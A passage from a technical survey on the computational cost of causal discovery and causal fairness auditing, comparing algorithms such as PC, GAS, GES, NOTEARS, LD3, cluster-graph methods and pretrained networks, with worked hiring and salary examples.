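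Most of the computation goes into steps 2 to 4. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes PC as efficient for sparse graphs and impractical for dense ones. The worst case is a graph so dense that PC never deletes an edge. It then has to test each of the C(d, 2) pairs of attributes with every subset of the other d − 2, which comes to

C(d, 2) × 2ᵈ⁻² tests,

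where C(d, 2) = d(d − 1)/2. The times below assume that a test takes one millisecond.

| Attributes | Tests, no limit | Time | Tests, at most three conditioning attributes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,520 | 12 seconds | 4,185 | 4 seconds |
| 20 | about 50 million | 14 hours | 187,720 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | about 117 billion | 3.7 years | about 1.6 million | 27 minutes |

Capping the conditioning sets at three attributes cuts the running time from years to minutes, but it assumes that three are always enough to separate two attributes with no direct connection. If there are no hidden common causes, three are enough whenever no attribute has more than three direct causes, because conditioning on the direct causes of one of the two attributes separates them. But if gender influences hiring only through four separate attributes, separating gender from hiring requires conditioning on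 all four, so the capped algorithm would leave an edge between them. An auditor could easily mistake this edge for direct discrimination.

### Sparse graphs and large cliques

Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, prove that the number of tests needed is polynomial in the number of attributes, N, if no attribute is directly connected to more than a fixed number k of others. PC's search for edges then needs on the order of Nᵏ⁺² tests. Allowing for hidden common causes makes the search harder, because the attributes that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either one. The usual algorithm for that case, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), can take exponentially many tests even on a sparse graph. Claassen and colleagues' variant, FCI+, needs at most on the order of N²⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ tests.

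Polynomial bounds can still be very large. With 30 attributes and k = 3, the two expressions come to about 24 million and 590 trillion. Claassen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is infeasible for large N, but they expect typical runs to need far fewer tests.

The FCI+ result doesn't contradict the NP-hardness theorem because FCI+ produces a different kind of graph. A Bayesian network has only single-headed arrows, so in Chickering and colleagues' construction it must contain either C → F or F → C. An FCI+ graph can also contain a double-headed arrow, C ↔ F, which stands for a hidden common cause. Every group in the construction then takes the same form, so the graph contains no information about how to break cycles.

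However, the number of direct connections is a crude measure of difficulty. Suppose gender directly influences 29 other attributes that don't influence one another. The graph has only 29 arrows, but PC tests each one conditioning on every subset of gender's other 28 neighbours. That takes about 7.8 billion tests, or 90 days at a millisecond each.

*On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, March 2026) gives a better measure. An equivalence class can be drawn as an "essential graph", which has an arrow where an edge points the same way in every member of the class and an undirected edge where the direction varies. The measure, s, is the number of attributes in the graph's largest undirected clique, a group in which undirected edges connect every pair. In both the hiring graph and the 30-attribute example, s is 2.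 It is at most one more than the maximum number of direct connections, and is often much smaller.

Their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS), needs at most pᴼ⁽ˢ⁾ tests, where p is the number of attributes and O(s) means at most a constant multiple of s. It saves tests by identifying which attributes come earlier in the causal order while it is still deleting edges. If conditioning on an attribute makes two independent attributes dependent, that attribute must be a collider or a descendant of one, so the algorithm sets it aside for later. Once it has a group of early attributes, it conditions on all of them together in later tests and searches only through subsets of the rest. It stops enlarging these subsets when the attributes it is working on no longer contain a large enough clique. In the 30-attribute example, it would stop after subsets of two and use at most about 24,000 tests,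 which would take about 24 seconds.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that relies on independence tests needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 of them. A clique of s attributes has exactly that many subsets with at most s − 2 members. If an algorithm never conditions on one of these subsets, a different graph, with one edge of the clique missing, is consistent with every test result, so the algorithm can't tell the two graphs apart. Even checking a correct guess therefore takes this many tests. The minimum is 1,013 tests for s = 10, about a million for s = 20, and about 1.07 billion for s = 30, which would take 12 days at a millisecond each.

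| Source | What the algorithm must find | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickering and colleagues | The smallest Bayesian network | Hidden variables possible, at most three parents or more | NP-hard |
| Claassen and colleagues | The equivalence class, with signs of hidden causes | Faithfulness, at most k direct connections | Polynomial for fixed k |
| Franquesa Monés and colleagues | The equivalence class | Faithfulness to a graph over the recorded attributes | Exponential in s |

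Unlike NP-hardness, the lower bound doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, but it applies only to algorithms that learn through independence tests. Neither result rules out a quick answer on a sparse dataset. Because s is a property of the unknown graph, someone with a wide table can't know before starting how much computation the search will need.

In simulations, GAS was fast but not always accurate. On sparse graphs of 40 attributes, GAS took 0.04 seconds and PC took 1.8, but GAS's output differed from the true graph by 381 edge changes on average, compared with 105 for PC. On the densest graphs of 50 attributes, a version of GAS with some additional tests found 75% of the true connections, while PC found only 9%. PC had deleted most of the real edges, presumably because its tests failed to detect weak dependences, as with the hiring data. On a real dataset about aircraft wings, GAS ran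 46 tests and PC ran 104, but only PC correctly identified that the angle of the wing, which the experimenters had set, had no causes among the other variables.

### The cost of a single test

A millisecond per test is reasonable for some data but far too optimistic for other data. If all relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, a program can compute the correlations between attributes once and then run each test on a small matrix, regardless of the number of rows.

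Kernel tests can detect almost any form of dependence, but they compare every row with every other row. For a dataset of 48,000 rows, the resulting matrix has 2.3 billion entries and takes about 18 gigabytes of memory. Exact calculations with a matrix for n rows take on the order of n³ steps, which here means about 30 hours per test at the speed assumed earlier. The 1.6 million tests of the capped search on 30 attributes would take more than 5,000 years.

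Splitting the rows into 48 blocks of 1,000, testing each block and combining the results would cut the time for one test to about 48 seconds, but the test on each block has less power to detect a weak dependence. Other shortcuts make assumptions about the data. *Efficient Ensemble Conditional Independence Test Framework for Causal Discovery* (2025) left one fast kernel test out of its comparison because the test gave highly unstable results on strongly non-Gaussian data.

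For discrete attributes, counting takes little compute, but the cells soon contain too few rows. Testing two attributes with 10 values each, conditional on three others with 10 values each, divides the data into 100,000 cells. A dataset of 48,000 rows would average less than half a row per cell. In the hiring data, conditioning on just two attributes leaves one cell with only four people, the unmarried men whom the firm hired in sales. A test with so few rows per cell will rarely find a dependence, so PC tends to delete the edge. This shortens the search, but the graph may be missing a real path from the sensitive attribute to the decision.

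### Scores, gradients and graphics processors

Score-based methods avoid individual tests by giving each graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) starts with no edges, repeatedly adds whichever edge improves the score most, then removes edges in the same way until no removal helps. Adding or removing an edge changes only part of the score, so the program doesn't have to refit the whole graph. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), a comparison of discovery algorithms by Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, notes that GES is guaranteed to find the best-scoring graph if the data match the statistical model. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness theorem, because the theorem's hard cases break that condition. Exact searches that don't need such a condition could handle 30 variables by 2013, or up to 60 if the graph was sparse enough,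 according to Claassen and colleagues.

LiNGAM instead assumes linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. Under these conditions, the direction of each arrow can be inferred from the data. Regressing an effect on its cause leaves a residual that is independent of the cause, while the reverse regression leaves a residual that depends on the effect. LiNGAM can therefore identify a single graph where PC and GES return an equivalence class. Many fairness datasets violate its assumptions because they mix categorical and numerical variables.

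Continuous-optimisation methods replace the search through separate graphs with the adjustment of a matrix W, in which each entry is the strength of one possible arrow. NOTEARS, the best known of them, minimises the prediction error subject to the condition

tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where W ∘ W squares each entry, exp is the matrix exponential and tr adds up the diagonal. The expression in effect adds up all routes that lead from a variable back to itself, so it equals zero only if the graph has no cycles. Because it changes smoothly with W, a program can follow its gradient, as it would when training a neural network. Each evaluation takes on the order of d³ steps. The NP-hardness doesn't disappear, however, because the program may settle on a solution that is only better than its close neighbours.

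*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) timed many of these methods on sparse simulated graphs. The table lists average times for six of them.

| Method | Approach | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Independence tests | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |
| DirectLiNGAM | Linear, non-Gaussian | 1.3 s | 2.1 s |
| DAGMA | Continuous optimisation | 2.4 s | 3.2 s |
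| GES | Score | 1.6 s | 7.8 s |
| NOTEARS | Continuous optimisation | 9.4 s | 35.6 s |
| GraN-DAG | Neural network | 119 s | 212 s |

PC took two seconds on 20 variables, compared with a worst case of 14 hours, so sparsity does eliminate most of the computation. Larger problems can also be manageable. CausalSAGE, a gradient-based method presented in *No More Maybe-Arrows* (2026), took 2.8 seconds on 11 variables and about 12 minutes on 724, using a single ordinary processor. Its running time grew roughly in line with the number of variables.

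Other recent methods are much slower. The method in *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) took up to an hour and a half on graphics processors (GPUs) for graphs of about 10 variables, and up to 12 hours for 50. Scaling to more variables is still a research problem for nonlinear relationships. The benchmark in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (October 2026) starts with 25 variables and doubles the number until at most one method can finish within 24 hours. It also records runs that exceed the 40 gigabytes of memory on its GPUs.

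Faster methods can produce less useful graphs. *CAFE* (2026) compared NOTEARS with the newer DAGMA in a system that uses causal graphs to construct inputs for prediction models. On a medical dataset, discovery took 21.7 seconds with NOTEARS and 1.6 seconds with DAGMA. But across the datasets tested, the system performed about 3% to 17% worse with DAGMA's graphs. When discovery takes only seconds, the slower method seems the better choice.

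GPUs speed up PC by running many of its independence tests at the same time. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) cites speedups of up to 1,000 times over a single processor thread, which would cut the worst case for 30 attributes from 3.7 years to about 32 hours. But each additional attribute slightly more than doubles the number of tests, so adding about nine more would bring the worst case back to 3.7 years. For tables with many attributes, it may be more useful to learn only the part of the graph around the decision, or to group attributes into clusters.

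### Different algorithms, different verdicts

Even when discovery finishes quickly, the fairness verdict can depend on which algorithm produced the graph. Binkytė and colleagues applied four algorithms, PC, FCI, GES and SBCN, to two standard datasets. SBCN was designed for fairness work and uses a different notion of cause, drawing an arrow from one event to another when the first comes before the second and makes it more likely. The researchers gave all the algorithms a rough time order, so that a later attribute could not cause an earlier one. They then calculated several causal effects from each graph. A positive effect means discrimination against the disadvantaged group, and a value of 0.1 is a difference of 10 percentage points.

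The first dataset, Compas, contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The sensitive attribute was race, the outcome was a new violent offence within two years, and the other attributes were age, sex and prior convictions. PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. This disagreement is serious because Binkytė and colleagues treat any direct effect as discriminatory. The estimated total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125.

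Estimates also differed within the output of a single algorithm. PC left the edges between race and age and between race and sex undirected, so the researchers tried the possible directions. When both edges pointed away from race, the effect through inadmissible attributes, here age and sex, was 0.096. Reversing only the edge between race and age changed it to −0.064. The first graph implies indirect discrimination against non-white defendants and the second implies indirect discrimination in their favour. Both graphs belong to the same equivalence class, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish them.

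The second dataset was Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute and income as the outcome. Only SBCN found a direct arrow from sex to income. Effects through inadmissible attributes ranged from −0.003 to 0.184 with PC and FCI, again depending on undirected edges, but the lowest value with GES was 0.119. For effects through education, which the researchers considered admissible, PC and FCI gave positive values of up to 0.132, while GES gave either zero or −0.027.

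Background knowledge could narrow some of these ranges. The researchers placed race, sex and age at the same point in the time order, which allowed graphs in which age causes race. Age doesn't change a person's race, so those graphs can be discarded. The reverse direction is hardly more plausible, because race doesn't determine age either. The association probably comes from how people ended up in the dataset, such as who gets arrested and at what age, which neither arrow represents. A graph that accounted for this selection might give different effects again.

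Few fairness studies had checked for this sensitivity. Earlier causal fairness work had either assumed that the graph was known or relied on one implementation of PC, according to a longer version of the same paper (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022). *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2024) notes that learned graphs often conflict with expert knowledge in complex domains, so disagreement may also be common elsewhere.

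These datasets had only five and seven attributes, so PC would need at most 80 and 672 tests respectively, which would take less than a second at a millisecond per test. Faster hardware would not have resolved any of the disagreements. Someone who uses a learned graph for a fairness audit should therefore run more than one algorithm, calculate the effect for every plausible direction of the undirected edges, and report the whole range.

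## Using part of the graph, or none

Many fairness questions depend on only a few arrows in the causal graph. Testing whether gender directly affects hiring requires knowing the direct causes of the hiring decision, but not the arrows among the other attributes. Building a counterfactually fair classifier requires only a list of attributes that gender doesn't influence. Methods that take advantage of this can be thousands of times faster than learning the full graph. Each replaces the missing knowledge with assumptions, and can give a wrong answer when those assumptions are false.

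### Direct causes of the decision

LD3, which Maasch, Gan and colleagues present in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, looks for an arrow from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. It works in three steps:

1. Test how each other attribute relates to the sensitive attribute and to the outcome. Drop attributes that are unrelated to both, or that relate to the outcome only through the sensitive attribute.
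2. Test whether each remaining attribute still depends on the outcome, given the sensitive attribute and nearly all the other remaining ones. Those that do are direct causes.
3. Test whether the sensitive attribute and the outcome are independent given the direct causes. If they are not, report an arrow between them.

LD3 needs at most five tests per attribute plus a final one. For a dataset with 30 attributes, it needs at most 141 tests, compared with about 117 billion for PC in the worst case. In the hiring data, LD3 would identify department and marital status as direct causes, find gender and hiring independent given both, and correctly report no direct discrimination.

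The tests in step 2 need a lot of data, however. With 30 two-valued attributes, a test may condition on 28 of them at once, which divides the rows into about 268 million cells. The number of tests grows slowly, but on a table with many categorical attributes, each test may have little chance of detecting a weak dependence.

LD3 assumes faithfulness. It also assumes that the outcome causes none of the recorded attributes and that the data include every direct cause of the outcome, though variables elsewhere in the graph can be hidden. When Maasch and colleagues gave LD3 perfect answers to its independence tests, it found exactly the direct causes in 90 random graphs of 5 to 500 attributes.

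They also tried LD3 on 6,150 Compas records, with race as the sensitive attribute and two outcomes: the risk score that the Compas software gave each defendant, and actual reoffending within two years. For the risk score, LD3, PC and another local method, LDECC, all found an effect of race that the recorded attributes did not explain. Only LD3 identified juvenile offences as a direct cause of the score, which the software's developer says they are. For reoffending, LD3 found no significant direct effect of race at any of three test settings, while PC and LDECC alternated between finding a highly significant effect and finding none. On average, PC and LDECC took 46 times as long as LD3.

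The difference in speed was larger on records of more than 20,000 patients waiting for a liver transplant. PC ran 479 to 1,021 times as many tests as LD3 and took 2,295 to 5,870 times as long. It also drew an arrow from weight to sex. All three methods found evidence that sex directly affected who received a liver, so in this case the extra computation did not change the conclusion.

To measure the size of a direct effect, Maasch and colleagues use an average over the other direct causes m:

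Σₘ (E[Y | S = man, m] − E[Y | S = woman, m]) · P(m)

They warn that a value of zero does not rule out discrimination. In College I, where one department favours men by 60 points and the other favours women by 60, the average is zero. Step 3 would still detect the dependence within departments.

A missing direct cause is the more serious danger. Suppose the hiring data had no department column. The firm hired 45% of married men and 35% of married women, and 25% of unmarried men and 15% of unmarried women. LD3 would count the 10-point gap in both groups as direct discrimination, although all of it comes from the choice of department, which the firm regards as legitimate.

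### Choosing attributes with independence tests

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, use independence tests to decide which attributes a classifier may use. Their goal is a weaker form of justifiable fairness in which K contains only the admissible attributes, usually called interventional fairness. Someone has to list the admissible attributes, but nobody has to supply a graph. (CausalPre, which also needs no graph, changes the training rows instead of choosing columns.)

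The first algorithm, SeqSel, examines the other attributes one at a time. It keeps any attribute that is independent of the sensitive attribute given some subset of the admissible ones, because such an attribute adds no information about the sensitive one. It then keeps any attribute that is independent of the label given the admissible attributes and those already kept. An attribute kept in this second step may reveal the sensitive attribute, but an optimal classifier does not need it. SeqSel discards the rest.

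In the hiring data, marital status fails both tests, so the classifier can use only department. If it hires at the observed rates of 41% in engineering and 19% in sales, it selects 35.5% of men and 24.5% of women. The remaining 11-point gap comes entirely through department.

With n candidate attributes and |A| admissible ones, SeqSel needs on the order of 2^|A| · n tests. The second algorithm, GrpSel, reduces the dependence on n by testing many attributes at once. If the group is independent of the sensitive attribute, GrpSel keeps all of it. Otherwise, it splits the group randomly into halves and tests each half the same way. This takes on the order of 2^|A| · k · log n tests, where k is the number of attributes that fail. For example, finding 5 biased attributes among 1,000 takes at most 85 tests for each conditioning set, while testing every attribute individually takes 1,000. If most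 attributes are biased, splitting doesn't reduce the number of tests and can nearly double it.

Galhotra and colleagues counted the tests on real data. The two MEPS rows are from the same medical spending survey, with one and two admissible attributes.

| Dataset | SeqSel tests | GrpSel tests |
|---|---|---|
| MEPS, one admissible attribute | 343 | 247 |
| MEPS, two admissible attributes | 420 | 390 |
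| German Credit | 525 | 81 |
| Compas | 257 | 83 |
| Adult | 125 | 23 |

GrpSel finished within ten minutes on a laptop for every dataset. A test on Adult took about 8 seconds with one conditioning attribute and less than 10 seconds with 256, so large groups add little to the time. Classifiers trained on the selected attributes were also fairer. On Adult, once the admissible attributes were known, the sensitive attribute revealed less about the predictions than about the recorded labels (a score of 0.01 versus 0.03).

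Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms. In simulated datasets of 1,000 rows, SeqSel wrongly rejected about 5 harmless attributes out of 500, as expected from tests with a 1% false-positive rate. With 1,000 attributes, it wrongly rejected about 47. GrpSel made no such mistakes with up to 900 attributes and fewer than five with 1,000.

Both algorithms can reject a fair attribute that only an experiment could show to be fair, which lowers accuracy somewhat. They can also approve an unfair combination of attributes. Suppose a firm gave women form A in odd months and form B in even months, and did the reverse for men. If equal numbers of men and women applied each month, the form and the month would each be independent of gender, but together they would reveal it exactly. GrpSel would find that the pair depends on gender, split it, and keep both attributes. The faithfulness assumption rules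 out such coincidences, but it is not safe for data produced by an organisation's deliberate rules.

### Partly directed graphs

Discovery algorithms such as PC and GES usually leave some edges undirected. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, show how to choose attributes for a counterfactually fair classifier without resolving every direction. They divide the attributes into three types:

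- definite descendants, which the sensitive attribute influences in every graph that fits
- definite non-descendants, which it influences in none of them
- possible descendants, which it influences in some of them

A classifier that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph is correct.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the types can be found by searching the partly directed graph, without listing every graph in the equivalence class. The number of steps is at most proportional to the number of attributes times the number of edges times the number of neighbours that the sensitive attribute might influence. With 30 attributes, 60 edges and 10 such neighbours, the product is 18,000, and a computer can do that many steps in a tiny fraction of a second. This count excludes the steps needed to learn the partly directed graph, so the method avoids the ambiguity in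 the result of discovery but not the computation that discovery requires.

The problem is easier still if we assume that nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute. Every other variable is then either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant, and one quick search finds all the descendants. This makes counterfactual fairness as easy to achieve as with the full graph. The assumption is reasonable for sex, but it doesn't help with the hiring data, where every other variable is a descendant of gender, leaving no non-descendants to use.

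The experiments show how much accuracy this can cost. Zuo and colleagues generated 100 random graphs for each of four sizes and measured how much predictions changed when the sensitive attribute changed. The results for 10 attributes were:

| Attributes used | Average change in prediction | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the sensitive one | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
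| Definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 |

Strict fairness nearly doubled the error. With 40 attributes, it rose less, from 0.600 to 0.800. These figures don't reflect mistakes in causal discovery, because the researchers derived each partly directed graph from the true one.

On real records of 395 school pupils, GES found that sex influenced only four attributes: study time, going out, and alcohol consumption on workdays and at weekends. Dropping these and sex itself raised the error in predicted grades only from 3.49 to 3.51. The method counts as perfectly fair here only if sex did not influence any of the other attributes, as GES inferred.

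*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the classifier use descendants too, to recover accuracy. Training penalizes any difference between the classifier's predictions under do(S = man) and do(S = woman), with the admissible attributes held fixed. The penalty requires estimating the predictions under each intervention, which is not always possible from a partly directed graph.

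Both methods assume that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias. In Compas, selection probably explains the association between race and age. The rule that nothing causes race would still turn the undirected edge between them into race → age, and the 2022 method would then treat age as an effect of race and exclude it.

The 2024 method can also make a classifier less fair. It assumes that no undirected edge touches the sensitive attribute. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) tested it on dense simulated graphs that often violate this condition. With 45 attributes, the method's unfairness score was 0.302, compared with 0.061 for a model trained without a fairness constraint. Even when the method was given the correct partly directed graph, its score was 0.108.

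### Clusters of attributes

Chikahara's own method learns a graph of clusters of attributes instead of individual attributes. For example, a user might put marital status and family relationship in one cluster. The CLOC algorithm then tests for independence between clusters and doesn't have to determine the arrows inside them.

The cluster graph can also have undirected edges, so the causes of the sensitive attribute may remain uncertain. To estimate the effect of an intervention, one has to adjust for other attributes that create a non-causal association between the sensitive attribute and the prediction. A set that does this is called an adjustment set. Chikahara's algorithm lists candidates Z¹ to Zᴹ, at least one of which is valid for the true cluster graph. Since nobody knows which, training minimises

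prediction error + λ · maxₘ (unfairness estimated with Zᵐ)

where λ sets the importance of fairness. The classifier can only reduce the penalty by becoming fairer under the least favourable candidate. Six undirected edges at the sensitive cluster can produce up to 2⁶ = 64 candidates, the largest number in the experiments, and each one requires its own estimate.

Unfairness here is a distance between the distributions of predictions under different interventions. A direct calculation compares every pair of sensitive values and every pair of rows, which takes on the order of

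M · (sensitive values)² · (admissible values) · n²

steps. Chikahara compares each distribution with their average instead, and summarises each prediction with 128 random features. This reduces the cost to

M · (sensitive values) · (admissible values) · n · 128

For four combinations of gender and race, the second expression is 1,500 times smaller than the first with 48,000 rows, but only about eight times smaller with batches of 256 rows, the size used in the experiments. Both still grow with the number of combinations of admissible values, so three admissible attributes with 10 values each make both 1,000 times larger.

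Clustering doesn't guarantee a faster graph search either. The worst-case computation for CLOC is on the order of d² · 2ᵖ · (d + p²), where d is the number of clusters and p is the largest number of neighbours of any cluster. For PC, it is d² · 2ᵖ, with d and p counted over individual attributes. If p is 5 in both cases, CLOC's expression gives 288,000 for 15 clusters and PC's gives about 65,000 for 45 attributes. These figures ignore constant factors, and in Chikahara's simulations with 15 clusters, CLOC was much faster than PC. If the cluster graph doesn't yield a usable adjustment set, the method splits some clusters and learns the graph again, at worst repeating this until every attribute is separate.

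In simulations with 45 attributes and linear relationships, the method scored 0.020 for unfairness, compared with 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' 2024 method and 0.081 for an unconstrained model. With the correct graphs, the method's score fell to 0.013 and that of Zuo and colleagues' method to 0.018. Most of the advantage over Zuo and colleagues' method therefore seems to come from making fewer mistakes in graph discovery rather than from the worst-case penalty.

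The cluster method had a modest benefit on the Adult dataset. Its unfairness score was 0.014, compared with 0.018 for removing gender and race, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. The cluster method ranked people by income more accurately, with an area under the curve (the chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner) of 0.829 rather than 0.805.

Besides faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the method assumes that the clusters don't form a cycle, which a sensible-looking grouping can violate. For example, suppose childhood address affects education, which affects current address. Putting both addresses in one cluster makes that cluster both a cause and an effect of education. There may then be no valid set among the candidate adjustment sets, and a classifier can have a low penalty while the sensitive attribute still affects its decisions.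 When Chikahara created such cycles in simulations with 15 attributes, the method's unfairness score was 0.072, about the same as the 0.071 from just removing the sensitive attributes.

### Auditing across many graphs

When the graph is uncertain, another option is to repeat the audit for many plausible graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) draw repeated random samples from the training data and run a discovery algorithm on each. They list every graph in each resulting equivalence class and fit structural equations to each one. For each person in the test data, they then compute a counterfactual under every graph and check whether the classifier's decision changes. This gives a range of switch rates instead of a single number.

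| Dataset | Random samples | Graphs without constraints | Graphs with a causal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three attributes | 100 | 327 | 109 |
| Compas | 100 | 1,061 | 352 |
| Adult | 10 | 470 | 16 |

Without a rule for the causal order, such as "race, age and sex come before criminal record", the Compas audit needs 1,061 sets of structural equations and about 1.3 million counterfactuals for its 1,230 test cases. That is manageable with the linear equations used here, but if ten attributes form a clique of undirected edges, the equivalence class has at least 10!, or about 3.6 million, graphs. A table with many attributes would require either strong constraints or a random sample of graphs.

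With the causal order, changing defendants in the Compas data from white to Black switched 42% of a random forest's "will not reoffend" predictions to "will reoffend", and 27% of a logistic regression's. For a third classifier, the 95% interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%. That precision is misleading because the interval accounts for disagreement among the discovered graphs, but not for hidden causes or the choice of linear equations.

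Adding constraints can reverse an audit's conclusion. On the Adult dataset, the unconstrained audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. After Valério and colleagues specified a causal order, the audit found, with high confidence, discrimination against women.

A wrong constraint can produce a result as convincing as a correct one does. In the simulated data, a correct causal order gave a switch rate of 58% for logistic regression (interval 50% to 67%). Prohibiting the arrow from the sensitive attribute to one of the two predictors instead gave a rate of 0.4% (interval 0% to 6.7%). An auditor who wrongly ruled out that arrow would confidently conclude that a biased classifier was fair.

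### Pretrained models

Pretrained models do most of their computation in a single training run, before using any real data. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, learns from millions of synthetic prediction tasks, each generated from a random causal model. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) explains that TabPFN uses real data only when making predictions, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt. But TabPFN predicts labels as they were recorded, so if the labels reflect discrimination, accurate predictions can reproduce it.

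*FairPFN* (2025) adapts this approach to causal fairness. It trains a network on synthetic datasets in which a protected attribute biases the outcome. Each variable is a function of a randomly weighted combination of others, with some connections removed at random and Gaussian noise added. The equations behind every dataset are known, so the network can learn to remove the protected attribute's effect, which nobody can observe directly in real data. Users then supply only observational data, without a graph.

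The developers pretrain the network once. Each new dataset then needs only a pass through it, with no independence tests, graph search or further training. That pass can still be slow on a large table, because standard transformer attention compares every row with every other, as kernel tests do. But the amount of computation does not depend on how many causal graphs fit the data.

A pretrained network can't extract causal information that the data don't contain. The hiring data, for example, don't determine whether the married woman who applied to sales would have had a 43% or a 50% chance had she been a man. The network's output is one of these answers, or an average of them, depending on how often the equations behind each occurred in its synthetic training data. The choice of generator for that data therefore replaces the causal graph, and is harder for an auditor to inspect. An expert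 who knows that a particular arrow is impossible can add that constraint to PC, but would probably have to change the generator and repeat the pretraining to add it to the network.

It is unclear how well this works when real data differ from synthetic data. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* suggests that training on causal models may make TabPFN rely less on misleading correlations with sensitive attributes. It also notes that researchers have not yet evaluated the model's fairness in detail when such correlations are present, or when the population changes between training and use.

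Selection is a plausible source of error. Suppose a firm has records only of the people it hired, and it required higher qualifications from women. The women in the data will be better qualified on average than the men, even if men and women in the population are equally qualified. A network trained only on synthetic datasets without selection could wrongly treat this difference as an effect of gender on qualifications. Removing that effect would lower the women's predicted performance, penalising them for having met a higher standard.

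## Computing counterfactual and path-specific effects

Given a causal graph, calculating an effect can require anything from a few additions to solving an optimisation problem with billions of unknowns. The work depends on how much is known about the structural equations, how densely the graph connects the attributes, and whether hidden causes affect several attributes.

### Three steps in a linear model

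Suppose an employer's salary offers, in thousands of dollars, follow two linear equations, where S is 0 for women and 1 for men:

experience = 4 + 2·S + U₁
offer = 30 + 3·experience + 1·S + U₂

A woman with 5 years of experience receives an offer of 47. The offer she would have received as a man takes three steps to calculate:

1. Infer the unobserved terms. U₁ = 5 − 4 = 1, and U₂ = 47 − 30 − 3·5 = 2.
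2. Change the sensitive attribute by setting S to 1.
3. Recompute. Her experience becomes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 years, and her offer becomes 30 + 21 + 1 + 2 = 54.

As a man, she would have received 7 more. To isolate the direct path, the program keeps her experience at 5 in the third step, which gives an offer of 48. So 1 of the 7 comes directly from gender and 6 comes through experience. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, which is 2 × 3 = 6 for the path through experience. This effect is the same for everyone.

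The calculation takes about ten operations per person, or about half a million for a dataset of 48,000 people. Fitting a linear equation with 20 predictors to that dataset takes roughly 48,000 × 20², or 19 million, operations. Having many paths doesn't slow the third step, because recomputing takes one multiplication per arrow. The graph of 20 attributes has 262,144 paths from first to last but only 190 arrows.

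### Treewidth and twin networks

The linear example is easy partly because the woman's record determines U₁ and U₂ exactly. With categorical attributes, a record only narrows them down. The record of the married woman who applied to sales showed only that U₁ was at most 0.75. In such cases, the program has to sum over all the values the unobserved terms might take.

The size of that sum depends on treewidth, a measure of how interconnected a graph is. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, define it through a procedure for taking the graph apart:

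1. Link every two attributes that directly affect the same attribute, and ignore the directions of the arrows.
2. Remove the attributes one at a time. Before removing each one, link all its remaining neighbours to one another.
3. Record the largest group formed by a removed attribute and its neighbours at that moment.

The width of a removal order is the size of this largest group minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order. In the hiring graph, step 1 links department and marital status. Removing "hired" and then gender gives a group of three each time, so the treewidth is 2.

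Removing an attribute corresponds to summing over its values, which requires a table with one entry for each combination of values in the group. If each attribute has m values and the treewidth is w, the largest table has m^(w+1) entries. The largest table for the hiring graph has 8 entries. With ten-valued attributes, the largest table has a million entries for a treewidth of 5 and 100 billion for a treewidth of 10.

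A large number of attributes does not by itself make the treewidth large. The graph in which gender directly influences 29 other attributes has a treewidth of only 1, although PC needed about 7.8 billion tests to learn it. But a single attribute with ten direct causes makes the treewidth at least 10, because step 1 links all the causes to one another.

A counterfactual involves two versions of the same person, so the standard method builds a twin network. This has two copies of every attribute that has a cause, and both copies share the same unobserved terms. The program enters the recorded facts in one copy and changes the sensitive attribute in the other. Han and colleagues prove that the twin network's treewidth is at most 2w + 1. For two-valued attributes, this at most squares the size of the largest table:

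| Treewidth of the graph | Largest table | Largest table in the twin network, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 4.2 million |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | about 4.4 trillion |

Counterfactuals are therefore tractable, in the theoretical sense, whenever ordinary probabilities are. In practice, squaring can still make a calculation impossible. A table with 4.4 trillion entries would take 73 minutes to fill at a billion entries per second and about 35 terabytes to store. The worst case may be rare, however. For random networks of 50 to 300 nodes, Han and colleagues found twin-network widths that were always less than twice those of the original networks, and often much less.

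### Counterfactual queries without a model

That result requires a fully specified model, including every equation and the distribution of every unobserved term. Other theoretical work starts with only a list of statements, such as "the firm hires 37% of men" and "making every applicant a woman would lower the hiring rate by at least 10 points". The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any causal model makes all the statements true.

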